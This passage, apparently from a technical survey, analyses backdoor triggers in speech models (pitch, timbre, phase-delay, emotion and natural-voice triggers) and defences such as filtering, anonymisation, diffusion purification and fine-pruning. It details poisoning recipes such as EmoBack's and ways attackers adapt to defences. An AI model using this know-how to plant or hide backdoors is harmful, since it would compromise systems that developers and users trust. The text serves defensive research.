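To recover the speech X, the defender would have to compute X = Y/H, but they have only the recording Y and don't know the room's effect H. If the recording has a strength of 6 at some frequency, the speech might have had a strength of 6 in a room that left it unchanged, or 3 in a room that doubled it. More generally, replacing X with X/G and H with HG gives the same recording for any G that is never zero. The defender can't tell from one recording which pair is right without outside knowledge of what speech and rooms are like.

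Knowing H may not be enough to recover X either. A real recording contains some noise N, so Y = HX + N, and dividing by H gives X + N/H. If the room reduces a frequency to a hundredth of its strength, dividing by H makes the noise at that frequency a hundred times stronger.

The rule that no part of the signal contains the trigger alone is exact only for the spectrum of the whole recording. In a spectrogram, echoes spill into later time frames. *Blind Signal Dereverberation for Machine Speech Recognition* (2022) uses medium-sized rooms with a T60 of 0.5 seconds, which means the room's impulse response takes that long to lose 60 decibels of power. If the decay is steady, the echo loses only half its power over a 25-millisecond frame, so a pause just after a word contains echo but no new speech. A mask could delete the echo in that pause, but the echoes that overlap the words would remain.

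Some dereverberation systems estimate the missing information. *Dereverberation using joint estimation of dry speech signal and acoustic system* (2020) estimates the speech and the room's impulse response together from the echoing recording. *Speech dereverberation constrained on room impulse response characteristics* (2024) also requires the estimated response to have realistic acoustic properties, and removes echo about as well as the model it builds on. Neither was designed to stop backdoors, and a system can make speech sound cleaner while leaving enough of the echo for a backdoored network to recognise.

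Some transformations are easier to undo. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log|Y| = log|H| + log|X|. If H acts within a single frame, as a microphone's tone colour does, it adds the same amount to every frame, and subtracting the recording's average log spectrum removes it. Many speech systems do this routinely. A room's echo lasts for many frames, so the subtraction removes only part of it.

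### When the altered recording could be genuine

A defender who knew that an attacker had raised a recording by five semitones could simply lower it again. The difficulty is that some people naturally have high voices. Suppose that the altered recording S(x) sounds just like a clean recording x′ of someone else. In the extreme case the two waveforms are identical, and a purification method F must treat them identically:

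if S(x) = x′, then F(S(x)) = F(x′)

If the filter F lowers the attacker's recording to its original pitch, it also lowers the pitch of an innocent speaker's recording. This conflict rarely arises when the trigger is a beep, because ordinary speech doesn't contain the beep.

How much the conflict matters depends on the model's task. A word recogniser should give the same answer for a high voice and a low one, so a defender could convert all incoming speech to a standard voice. For a speaker recogniser, that conversion would remove the information used to tell speakers apart.

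Other transformations can't be reversed even by someone who knows what they were. *Fake the Real* (2023) describes voice conversion as changing a speaker's identity, prosody and emotion while keeping the words. After conversion, two people saying the same word may sound almost the same, and the defender can't tell from the result which of them spoke. Emotional conversion, which *EmoAttack* (2024) writes as x′ = EVC(x, e), keeps the speaker's identity and the words but replaces the original emotion with a chosen one, e. The defender may not need to recover the original, though, because converting the recording to any other voice or emotion might disable the trigger.

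### PBSM without its high note

PBSM, from Cai and colleagues, raises the clip's pitch and hides a short high note in its loudest part, so the note's position varies between clips.

A defender might filter out unusually high sounds. To estimate the effect, Cai and colleagues gave the backdoored ResNet-18 clips with the raised pitch but no note. The attack success rate fell from 95.78% to 65.04% on the ten-word dataset and from 96.63% to 70.62% on the thirty-word one. They conclude that the raised pitch works as a trigger by itself and that filtering can't remove it.

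The note still accounted for about 31 percentage points of the success on ten words. Without it, the attack also did worse than one trained with only the pitch change from the start, which succeeded on 85.65% of clips. A network that learns both cues apparently relies less on the pitch, so adding the note strengthens PBSM but leaves it weaker than a pitch-only attack if a filter removes the note.

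Cai and colleagues left the note out instead of running a filter. A real filter would also remove some of the speech and might leave traces of the note, so the true figure could be higher or lower. In another test, they played triggered clips through computer speakers to a phone half a metre away, and PBSM succeeded 53% of the time on average across four networks. They attribute this result to equipment that may not capture high-pitched signals well; if so, the equipment acted as a filter.

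Their other attack, VSVC, converts clips to a chosen person's timbre and has no separate note to remove. It succeeded on 91.33% to 99.17% of clips across five chosen voices and four networks. An attacker who wants several backdoors in one model needs voices that the network won't confuse, so VSVC computes a voiceprint for each candidate and picks the voices furthest apart. With three backdoors in ResNet-18, choosing voices this way raised the average success rate from 91.24% to 97.78%.

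Cai and colleagues did not test filtering against VSVC, which succeeded 80% of the time in the loudspeaker test. They say filtering would obviously have little effect because the attack changes the whole recording. This is plausible because no single frequency band contains a person's timbre. However, every poisoned clip, and no clean clip, had passed through the same conversion software. The network may have learned traces left by the software as well as the voice, and a filter might remove those traces. Testing the backdoored network with the chosen person's real voice, which lacks them, would help show how much the backdoor depends on them.

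### When the speaker's own voice is the trigger

Krčo and colleagues show that a real voice alone can trigger a backdoor. They first trained speech models to distinguish 251 audiobook readers, which made information about the speaker easier for the models to use. They then trained the models to output "I am hacked" when a target person spoke and to transcribe everyone else normally. The training data included cloned speech, but they tested the backdoor on real recordings from sessions they had kept out of training, so traces of cloning software can't explain its success.

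Since nobody alters the speech, even a perfect filter would leave the trigger in place. Krčo and colleagues tested three kinds of distortion on Whisper, with the actor Judi Dench as the target. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Change to the recording | Attack success rate | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 14.3 |
| Noise 10 decibels weaker than the speech | 81.4% | 27.7 |
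| Room echo with a T60 of 0.3 seconds | 83.5% | 25.4 |
| Telephone band, 300–3,400 Hz | 53.2% | 49.0 |

The telephone filter roughly halves the average success rate, but its effect varies widely between runs. Three rates between 0% and 100% can have this average and standard deviation only if one is below about 3% and another is above about 96%, so the filter almost eliminated the backdoor in one run and barely affected it in another. Krčo and colleagues suggest that some of the cues to the speaker's identity lie outside the telephone band. If so, the model's reliance on those cues depends on chance differences in training, which a defender can't see in advance.

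The backdoor also responded to some innocent people with voices similar to the target's. A version that targeted Naomi Watts fired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers, and the errors came from ten of them. A filter that treated all such voices as attacks would harm people who merely sound like the target.

Because the model's job is to transcribe speech, the defender can change the speaker's voice. Krčo and colleagues tested two methods of voice anonymisation. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but keeps its rhythm and intonation, while ASR-BN generates a new recording of the same words in a different voice. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who adds anonymised clips of the target to the training data. Besides Whisper, they used Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio directly.

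| Model and target | Original voice | McAdams | McAdams, adaptive attacker | ASR-BN, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 7.3% | 74.0% | 64.4% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 3.4% | 99.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 9.6% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 12.9% | 97.4% | 90.5% |

ASR-BN worked even better than McAdams against the ordinary attack, reducing the attack's success rates on Qwen to 0.6% and 0%. Replacing the voice is therefore effective against this trigger unless the attacker has prepared for it.

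The adaptive results are harder to interpret. With McAdams, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the ordinary attack did on the original voice, possibly because the model learned to respond to the sound of anonymised speech in general. Unless the training data also included anonymised clips of other people with correct transcripts, nothing in training would have taught the model to distinguish those people from the target. The backdoor would then fire on anyone's anonymised speech, which would make it much easier to notice. These results cover only the target's clips, so they can't rule this out.

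### GDBack: the same frequencies at slightly different times

A transformation trigger doesn't have to change a voice audibly. In GDBack, Xiong and colleagues use an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others without making any of them stronger or weaker. One section of the filter is

A(z) = (r² − 2r cos(ω_c) z⁻¹ + z⁻²) / (1 − 2r cos(ω_c) z⁻¹ + r² z⁻²)

where ω_c sets the frequency with the longest delay and r, between 0 and 1, sets how narrow the delayed band is. To find the effect on a frequency ω, substitute z = e^(jω). If B is the denominator, the numerator equals e^(−2jω) times the complex conjugate of B. A number and its conjugate have the same size, and e^(−2jω) has size 1, so

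|A| = |B| / |B| = 1

The attack applies ten such sections in a row, and their combined magnitude |H| is still 1. The triggered recording therefore has the same magnitude as the original at every frequency (|Y| = |H||X| = |X|). A defender who compared the strength of each frequency over the whole recording would find no difference.

The trigger lies in the timing. Xiong and colleagues set r to 0.90 and centred the delay on 4 kHz, in audio sampled at 16 kHz. At that centre frequency, each section causes a delay of

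(1 + r)/(1 − r) + (1 − r)/(1 + r) = 19 + 0.05 = 19.05 samples

so ten sections cause a delay of about 190 samples, or 11.9 milliseconds. The lowest frequencies arrive only about 0.13 milliseconds late. Speech software typically starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so the energy around 4 kHz moves by about one frame relative to the rest of the voice. The spectrogram changes even though the spectrum of the whole recording doesn't.

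Xiong and colleagues varied the filter's settings on a network they had already backdoored. Sorting the settings by their calculated delay at 4 kHz shows a clear pattern.

| r | Number of sections | Delay at 4 kHz | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.4 ms | 0.60% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3.7 ms | 1.90% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 4.8 ms | 16.60% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5.7 ms | 39.20% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 7.1 ms | 67.90% |
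| 0.85 | 10 | 7.8 ms | 85.30% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9.5 ms | 94.40% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 11.9 ms | 98.70% |

The attack succeeds more often as the delay approaches the length of a frame step, whichever setting produces it. The delay must also be centred on the right frequency, since moving the centre by 500 Hz in either direction cut the success rate to 1.50% or less.

Anyone who knows the filter can easily remove this trigger, so the only obstacle is finding the right filter. When Xiong and colleagues applied the inverse, the network classified 0.10% of triggered recordings as the target speaker, compared with 0.20% of clean ones. The inverse doesn't amplify noise, because H has magnitude 1 at every frequency.

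### What the tests on GDBack measured

Xiong and colleagues tried four kinds of preprocessing on three networks trained to recognise 251 speakers. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector use features computed from the spectrum, while RawNet3 takes the raw waveform. Each entry gives benign accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Network | No preprocessing | Resampling to 8 kHz | Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | Small random phase changes | Random all-pass filter |
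|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% / 99.70% | 10.32% / 91.81% | 13.59% / 98.92% | 98.85% / 99.66% | 98.92% / 99.66% |
| x-vector | 99.56% / 98.71% | 9.98% / 78.40% | 13.39% / 96.82% | 99.56% / 98.65% | 99.56% / 98.75% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33% / 94.89% | 55.60% / 96.72% | 94.13% / 98.21% | 99.22% / 94.85% | 98.31% / 93.40% |

The random all-pass filter probably failed because a stable filter of this kind can only add delay, so it can't bring the late frequencies forward. The attack tolerates some extra delay, and it succeeded 99.90% of the time with 14 sections instead of ten.

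The low-pass results are ambiguous on two of the networks, even though the high attack success rates suggest that the defence failed completely. After filtering, ECAPA-TDNN misidentified about 86% of clean recordings. If it identified most of those as the target speaker, the high attack success rate could be due to the filtering rather than the trigger. The results do not include how often clean recordings receive the target label after filtering, which is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

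The RawNet3 results are firmer evidence. The model still identified 94.13% of clean filtered recordings correctly, so it can have assigned at most about 6% of them to the target speaker. With the trigger, it assigned 98.21% to the target speaker. It is odd that the trigger still worked after a filter that cuts off below 4 kHz, since the delay at 3.4 kHz is only about 2 milliseconds. The filter may have let through some energy near 4 kHz, or RawNet3 may respond to smaller delays than ECAPA-TDNN does.

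A defender could also filter the training data and retrain the network to recognise speakers from the lower frequencies alone. This would remove most of the delayed band from the poisoned recordings before the network could learn it. Nobody has tested this against GDBack, and an attacker could respond by centring the delay on a lower frequency. Xiong and colleagues found that the attack works over a broad range of centre frequencies when they retrain the network for each one.

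Echo and playback through the air didn't reliably remove the trigger either. With a simulated echo and a reverberation time (T60) of 0.8 seconds, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time on ECAPA-TDNN, while benign accuracy fell to 40.2%. Xiong and colleagues also played 200 triggered recordings per network from a phone to a computer one metre away. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on ECAPA-TDNN, 99.0% on x-vector and 78.0% on RawNet3.

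### A trigger that varies the volume

A room multiplies the spectrum of a recording. In one of two attacks from 2026, Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, multiply the waveform instead:

y(t) = A(t)x(t)

A(t) is a volume multiplier that rises and falls smoothly between 0.3 and 2.0, three times per recording. It changes all of the speech and adds no sound to the silences, so a filter again has nothing to cut out. Adjusting the overall volume doesn't remove the trigger, because it multiplies the loud and quiet parts by the same number.

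A defender who knows A(t) can restore the speech by dividing by it, since A(t) never reaches zero. Even without knowing A(t), a defender might be able to flatten much of the variation with automatic gain control, which continually turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. This would also flatten natural changes in loudness, but a speaker recogniser might still work. The paper tests fine-tuning, pruning and STRIP, but no filter or gain control, so it gives no evidence that this trigger would survive preprocessing.

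### Transformations that damage the speech

In JingleBack, Koffas and colleagues show that a strong transformation can cause errors without any backdoor. Two of their styles made clean models err about 70% of the time. Both raise the pitch by ten semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.78, and one also adds distortion and chorus. Listeners found these two styles the hardest to understand. Koffas and colleagues did not test any defences.

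Such errors add to the attack success rate only when the wrong answer is the target word. If they were spread evenly over the 29 wrong words in the dataset, about 2.4% of clips would receive the target label by accident. The share could be much higher if raised voices resembled that word. Measuring it on a clean model would show how much of the reported success comes from the backdoor. Repairing the model wouldn't undo the damage to the speech, so a defender might do better to reject these clips and ask the speaker to repeat the word.

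A defender can reject a recording without separating the trigger from the speech. Wang and colleagues' detector flags most recordings with a room trigger by distorting them and checking the model's answers. If the transformation damages the speech, a defender may not need the model to reject the recording.

Xiong and colleagues compared how well several attacks hide by scoring recordings with UTMOS, software that predicts how natural a recording would sound to listeners. Their scores can also be used to work out how well a simple detector would have performed. On their test recordings, flagging everything that scored 3 or below would have caught every PBSM recording and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean ones. The same rule would have caught 13.7% of recordings from Speed Master, an attack that changes the speed of speech, and only 1.0% from GDBack.

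The PBSM scores are surprising because ten listeners in Cai and colleagues' study judged 98% of PBSM clips natural-sounding. But that test used only five clips, probably one-second commands. Xiong and colleagues applied their own version of the attack to longer speech. Speech recorded on a phone in a noisy street would also score lower than clean test speech, so the false rejection rate in everyday use could be well above 0.6%.

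## Purifying audio with diffusion models

Filters and masks can only remove sound, and the mask network that Xin and Lv trained needed examples of the trigger to learn to remove it. To purify a recording with a diffusion model, which generates realistic audio, the defender first adds enough noise to the whole recording to hide a weak trigger but not the words. The model then reconstructs clean speech from the noisy version. It can learn to do this from ordinary recordings, without any examples of the trigger.

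Literature searches found no test of diffusion purification on an audio backdoor. Researchers have tested it on audio against a different kind of attack, and on backdoored image classifiers. Any claim about its effect on audio triggers is therefore a prediction from those results.

### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, developers take clean recordings and add random noise in many small steps until only noise is left. Step n adds noise with variance β_n and turns the existing signal down slightly. The list of β values is the noise schedule. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because the recording after t steps is

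x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) e, with a_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t)

where x is the clean recording and e is random noise with a variance of 1. If a_t is 0.81, for example, x_t contains the recording at 0.9 times its original amplitude, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44.

The network receives the noisy audio x_t and the step number, and learns to predict the noise e. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted noise and e. To predict the noise well, the network must learn which patterns are typical of speech. Once trained, it can generate new speech by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the noise it predicts.

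### How AudioPure works

*Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, a purifier built to stop adversarial perturbations. These are faint sounds that an attacker computes for one recording to make a normally trained network misclassify it. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be as loud as the attacker likes, and the network has learned from many training examples to respond to it.

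AudioPure uses DiffWave, a ready-made diffusion model for waveforms with a schedule of 200 steps. AudioPure adds the noise from the first few steps, normally three, to the incoming recording. DiffWave then runs the same steps backwards, removing some of the predicted noise each time. The classifier receives the result and needs no retraining.

A little algebra shows what has to happen for a trigger to disappear. Suppose that the recording is x + d, where d is the trigger, and that the model removes all the noise in one jump, as Wu and colleagues have it do in one of their tests. If ê is the noise it predicts, the output is

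(x_t − √(1 − a_t) ê) / √a_t = x + d + √((1 − a_t)/a_t) (e − ê)

If the network predicts the noise perfectly, ê equals e and the output is x + d, so the trigger survives and the defence fails. The trigger disappears only if the network's noise estimate includes it, which is most likely when the trigger is faint compared with the noise and doesn't resemble speech.

### How much noise buries a quiet trigger

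FlowMur's trigger, which STRIP missed, is 30 decibels weaker than the speech. Its strength relative to AudioPure's noise depends on the noise schedule. Wu and colleagues publish a schedule in which the noise variance β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 200 steps, so the first step adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.0001, or 0.01. They give these values for a second diffusion model, which works on spectrograms, but the first step seems to fit DiffWave too. When Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested AudioPure with one step in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, its results almost matched those of simply adding noise at 0.01.

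The calculation also depends on the loudness of the speech. In the same tests, noise at 0.01 was about 15 decibels weaker than the speech in LibriSpeech audiobooks and about 12 decibels weaker than that in VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips. The table uses 15 decibels. Its last two columns give the accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured on spoken digits under adversarial perturbations. They limited the perturbations to an amplitude of 0.002 or 0.016, which would be about 29 or 11 decibels below speech of this loudness.

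| Steps | Noise compared with speech | Trigger compared with noise | Accuracy, faint perturbation | Accuracy, strong perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.0 dB | −15.0 dB | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | −10.2 dB | −19.8 dB | 90% | 21% |
| 3 | −7.2 dB | −22.8 dB | 89% | 53% |
| 5 | −3.2 dB | −26.8 dB | 84% | 69% |
| 7 | −0.5 dB | −29.5 dB | 77% | 57% |
| 10 | +2.4 dB | −32.4 dB | 67% | 63% |

After one step, the noise has about 32 times the energy of FlowMur's trigger, and after three steps it has about 190 times. By the tenth step, the noise is louder than the speech.

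Without purification, the classifier got 3% of digits right under the faint perturbation. One purification step raised this to 94%, but each further step lowered it because the extra noise mainly damaged the words. Against the strong perturbation, one step didn't help and five steps worked best, at 69%. A defender who doesn't know how loud the trigger is can't choose a number of steps that suits both cases.

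Total energy can also mislead, because the noise covers all frequencies and a trigger may not. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the noise spreads evenly from 0 to 8 kHz, so a 40 Hz strip contains only 1/200 of its energy, which is 23 decibels less than the total. A steady tone with the same energy as FlowMur's trigger would be 15 decibels weaker than the noise overall after one step, but 8 decibels stronger than the noise within its own strip. Speech software usually groups frequencies into wider bands. In a 400 Hz band, the tone would be about 2 decibels weaker than the noise after one step and 10 decibels weaker after three. The noise should therefore mask a quiet tone less effectively than a quiet hiss.

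### Results on adversarial perturbations

Wu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence. After adjusting each perturbation 100 times, the attacker cut accuracy to 1% on an undefended classifier and on classifiers protected by low-pass filtering, downsampling or smoothing. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, kept accuracy at 71%. AudioPure kept it at 84% but lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 100% to 97%.

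Purifying the waveform, as AudioPure does, worked better than purifying the spectrogram. Under the same attack, which limited the perturbation's peak, accuracy was 84% with AudioPure and 71% with the spectrogram model. When the limit was on the perturbation's total energy instead, AudioPure still scored 84%, but the spectrogram model scored only 49%. However, AudioPure was slow, taking 1.02 seconds with three steps to process a one-second clip on a fast graphics card, compared with 0.10 seconds without purification.

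*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) applied diffusion to systems that check whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Here the equal error rate measures the verification system's own errors, which are accepting impostors and rejecting genuine speakers. The rate was 0.83% on ordinary recordings and 91.68% under attack. The purifier lowered the rate under attack to 7.09% but raised the rate on ordinary recordings to 1.25%. A version with much less training did better under attack, at 3.34%, but worse on ordinary recordings, at 2.51%.

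Those results are less impressive beside the simplest alternative in the same test, which was to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and not remove it. This gave 3.73% under attack and 2.28% on ordinary recordings. The purifier's clearer advantage was in sound quality. Five listeners compared 50 purified recordings with the originals and heard no difference in 52% of cases. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. The purifier had also trained on attacked recordings, which someone defending against an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

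### Does the noise or the denoising do the work?

In their July 2026 paper, Bai and colleagues separated AudioPure's two halves. They attacked a speaker-verification network and measured its equal error rate with the full purifier, with the added noise alone, and with the slight volume reduction but no noise.

| Treatment | Ordinary recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% |
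| One step, volume change only | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| One step, noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| One step, noise and denoising | 2.90% | 3.85% |
| Three steps, noise only | 5.70% | 5.95% |
| Three steps, noise and denoising | 6.40% | 7.00% |

The added noise provided nearly all the protection. With three steps, the denoiser made both error rates slightly worse. Skipping the denoiser also made the defence about ten times faster with one step and thirty times faster with three.

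With one step, the denoiser removed hardly any noise. The distortion in AudioPure's output was 12.49 decibels below the speech, compared with 12.42 decibels when Bai and colleagues only added noise at 0.01. AudioPure's published equations may explain why. In them, each backward step ends by adding a little fresh noise, and in the last step this noise is as strong as the noise from the first forward step. If the software follows the equations, one-step purification replaces the old noise with new noise.

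The denoiser seemed to help against an attacker who knew the defence and could adjust the perturbation to it. Under that attack, the equal error rate was 10.40% with AudioPure and 41.60% with plain noise. It is unclear how much of the gap reflects real protection, since the denoiser may only make the best perturbation harder to compute.

If the protection comes from noise, a backdoored network that still responds to its trigger in noise will defeat the purifier. Developers routinely add noise to training recordings, so many networks have been trained to work in noise. The natural-voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues, for example, still succeeded most of the time under noise 10 decibels weaker than the speech. By the calculation above, AudioPure adds about that much noise in two steps.

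One response to the trade-off between hiding triggers and preserving words is to vary the amount of noise added to each recording. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a detector to choose how strongly to purify each recording, to protect systems that tell synthetic voices from real ones. On one such system, this cut the equal error rate under attack from 64.17% to 25.00% and left the rate for ordinary recordings at zero. A band-pass filter did about as well, with rates of 23.33% under attack and 1.67% for ordinary recordings. When the attacker took the detector into account, the detector flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, and the others avoided the stronger purification. A trigger that sounds like normal speech might avoid it even if the attacker didn't take the detector into account.

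### Backdoored images

The closest evidence on backdoor triggers comes from images. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion to clean poisoned training sets. It first trains a classifier on the poisoned set, so the classifier learns the backdoor. Each training image then goes through five rounds of adding and removing noise, with 150 steps per round. The classifier labels the image at each of the last ten steps of every round, giving 50 labels per image. A clean image should keep its label throughout, while a triggered image should change from the attacker's label to its true one when the trigger stops working. DataElixir uses these changes to find the target label and the poisoned images, replaces each poisoned image with a purified version under a corrected label, and trains a new classifier.

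When 10% of the images in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, were poisoned, DataElixir found on average 97.92% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.27% of the clean ones. The attack success rate on the new classifiers averaged 1.51%. One of the attacks, WaNet, transforms the whole image by bending it slightly. DataElixir found 99.40% of the WaNet images and cut the attack success rate to 1.00%.

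This result is evidence that diffusion can deal with transformations. DataElixir could find the WaNet images only if the classifier's labels for them changed during purification, so purification must have disrupted the trigger. It didn't have to straighten the images, though, because a new classifier trained on slightly bent birds labelled "bird" shouldn't learn to associate bending with the attacker's label. WaNet's bend is also subtle, whereas raising a voice by five semitones raises every frequency by about a third.

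DataElixir also worked with a diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces. Against five attacks, it kept attack success rates between 0.64% and 1.36%, although accuracy on clean images fell to about 90%. This fits the audio finding that the noise provides much of the protection. Knowledge of what clean images look like seems to matter more for restoring the picture.

Purifying images as they arrive, which is closer to what AudioPure does, has worked less well. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure, the image method on which Wu and colleagues based AudioPure, and found that it only partly disabled triggers such as a small coloured square. In *BadToken* (2025), the defence blurred each image and used a diffusion model to restore the detail, but small patches often survived well enough to activate a backdoor in LLaVA, a model that describes images. These triggers are compact and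 conspicuous, so the nearest audio equivalent is probably a loud beep.

Purification can also fail because of the purifier's own training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on images that contained the attacker's white square, DataElixir missed 14.5% of the poisoned images with that trigger. The missed images made up only about 1.5% of the training set, but the attack still succeeded 99.76% of the time. A speech developer who trained the purifier and the classifier on the same poisoned collection would run the same risk. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can also compromise the purifier deliberately, by planting a backdoor in the diffusion model itself.

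### Predictions for audio triggers

Very quiet added sounds should be the easiest triggers to disable. FlowMur's trigger is about as strong as the faint perturbation in the table, against which one step worked well. The comparison isn't exact, because FlowMur's network has learned to recognise its trigger under speech with a thousand times its energy. But speech leaves pauses and unused frequencies where the trigger can be heard, and AudioPure's noise fills them. One to three steps may be enough if the trigger's energy is spread over many frequencies, but the defender will need more if it is concentrated in a few.

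Loud everyday sounds are more likely to survive. After three steps, a whistle as loud as the speech would still be 7 decibels louder than the noise, so any setting that preserves the words should preserve the whistle too. A denoiser trained only on clean speech might still remove the whistle, but one trained on recordings with background sounds could restore it as part of the recording. *SemPurify* (2026) describes an image purifier, SampDetox, that finds conspicuous triggers and applies heavy noise only to those areas. A similar method might remove a whistle between words with little damage to the speech.

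For a 21 kHz tone, the sampling rate matters more than the diffusion model. If the purifier works at 16 kHz, proper resampling removes the tone before purification starts. At 44.1 kHz, the tone would reach the model and might stand out clearly from the noise in its narrow frequency band.

Triggers that change pitch, timbre, rhythm or emotion should mostly survive, because the denoiser removes what resembles noise, and a high or sad voice is still speech. Wu and colleagues prove that adding noise always makes attacked and clean recordings more alike. Their proof would also cover these transformations, but it doesn't establish how much noise is enough. When a voice rises in pitch, its waveform soon stops lining up with the original, and the difference between the two has roughly twice the energy of the speech. That is about 2,000 times the energy of FlowMur's trigger. To mask this difference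 as thoroughly as one diffusion step masks FlowMur's trigger, the noise would have to be 18 decibels louder than the speech, and the words would be lost.

A trigger that is simply one person's voice should survive for the same reason. In speaker verification, a purifier has to preserve the speaker's identity to be useful. Bai and colleagues' 2023 purifier did this with only a small rise in errors on ordinary recordings.

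Room echo may be an exception. In a room where sound takes half a second to fade by 60 decibels, an echo loses 15 decibels in an eighth of a second, so even one step of noise would cover its later part. A denoiser trained mostly on recordings with little echo might then reconstruct the speech without that part. Bai, Zhang and Li noticed that their purifier reduced reverberation as well as noise. The early echoes would be harder to remove because they are strong and overlap the words. Nobody knows how much of the echo TrojanRoom needs to work.

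GDBack, which delays the frequencies around 4 kHz, could also be vulnerable. Speech is usually weak at high frequencies, so noise of equal strength at every frequency hides them first. In an example from the 2026 tests, most of the purifiers almost erased a high-frequency part of the speech. A denoiser that regenerated this part would be unlikely to reproduce the attacker's delay. But GDBack still worked on one network after a low-pass filter had weakened the same frequencies, so hiding them may not be enough to stop the attack.

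All these predictions assume the attacker doesn't prepare for purification. An attacker who expected it could run the poisoned clips through a public purifier before planting them, so the network learned whatever remained of the trigger. Krčo and colleagues did something similar with voice anonymisation, and their attack recovered. Preparing this way would be hardest with a trigger that the noise hides almost completely, because the purified clips would contain little for the network to learn.

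## Repairing the model by pruning and fine-tuning

Purification has to work on every recording that reaches the model. A defender who can change the model's weights could instead remove the backdoor once. The best-known repair is fine-pruning, which Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced in 2018. It needs some trusted clean recordings but no examples of the trigger.

### How fine-pruning works

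Each layer of a neural network consists of neurons that respond to patterns in the input. The strength of a neuron's response is its activation. Fine-pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean recordings through the network and average the activation of each neuron in a chosen layer, often the last convolutional one.
2. Rank the neurons from least to most active.
3. Remove neurons in that order by setting their weights to zero.
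4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little longer on clean recordings, to recover lost accuracy.

The method assumes that the network uses different neurons for the trigger and for speech. Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, so its neurons should stay largely inactive and rank first for pruning.

The table describes a made-up layer of six neurons that an attacker has trained to respond either to a beep or to a raised pitch. The last two columns show how much each neuron pushes the network towards the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

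| Neuron | Average activation on clean speech | Push from the beep | Push from the raised pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 0 | 2 |

Pruning neurons 1 and 2 removes all of the push from the beep but only 3% of the layer's activity on clean speech. It removes one ninth of the push from the raised pitch. To remove more than half of that push, the defender would have to prune four neurons, which account for 38% of the clean activity.

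Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. If a neuron has activation a, and δ is the error signal at the next layer, the gradient for the weight w that connects them is

∂L/∂w = aδ

A neuron that is silent on every clean recording has a = 0, so the loss on those recordings doesn't depend on w. Fine-tuning alone would therefore leave the beep's neurons almost unchanged. It could weaken the raised-pitch backdoor, because neurons 3 to 6 are active on clean speech and their weights will change. Combining pruning with fine-tuning makes sense when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

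### Which curve falls first

To evaluate pruning, researchers plot attack success rate and benign accuracy against the share of neurons removed. A real defender can see only benign accuracy, and will probably stop pruning when it starts to drop. The repair works if the attack success rate has already collapsed by then.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle at a fixed or random position | Everyday sound | Attack success fell first |
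| FlowMur | Very quiet, computer-tuned sound | Benign accuracy fell first, after more than half the neurons were gone |
| PBSM | Raised pitch plus a short high note | Both fell by almost the same amount |
| VSVC | Another person's timbre | Both fell by almost the same amount |
| Pmeta-TLA | Another person's timbre in part of the word | The two fell closely together |
| EmoBack, surprise | Emotional tone | Attack success fell first when many layers lost a few neurons |
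| EmoBack, neutral or sad | Emotional tone | Attack success fell much less than benign accuracy in half of the set-ups |

The papers behind these results describe pruning without any retraining afterwards, so the curves cover only the first three steps of fine-pruning.

Lan and colleagues tested the whistles, an earlier design called the natural backdoor attack, alongside their own FlowMur. They conclude that pruning can't separate FlowMur's neurons from normal ones. FlowMur's trigger is an added sound, so additive triggers don't always use separate neurons. The comparison is uneven, though, because the whistle attacks were much weaker to begin with, and a weak backdoor may collapse sooner for that reason alone.

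### Emotional triggers

EmoBack plants its backdoor in speaker-identification models using real emotional recordings, so the attacker doesn't need to synthesise speech. The attacker picks a target speaker and an emotion, deletes the target's own clips in that emotion, and relabels other people's clips in that emotion as the target speaker. The attacker then deletes surplus clips until the emotion makes up the desired share of the dataset. Every remaining clip in that emotion has the target's label.

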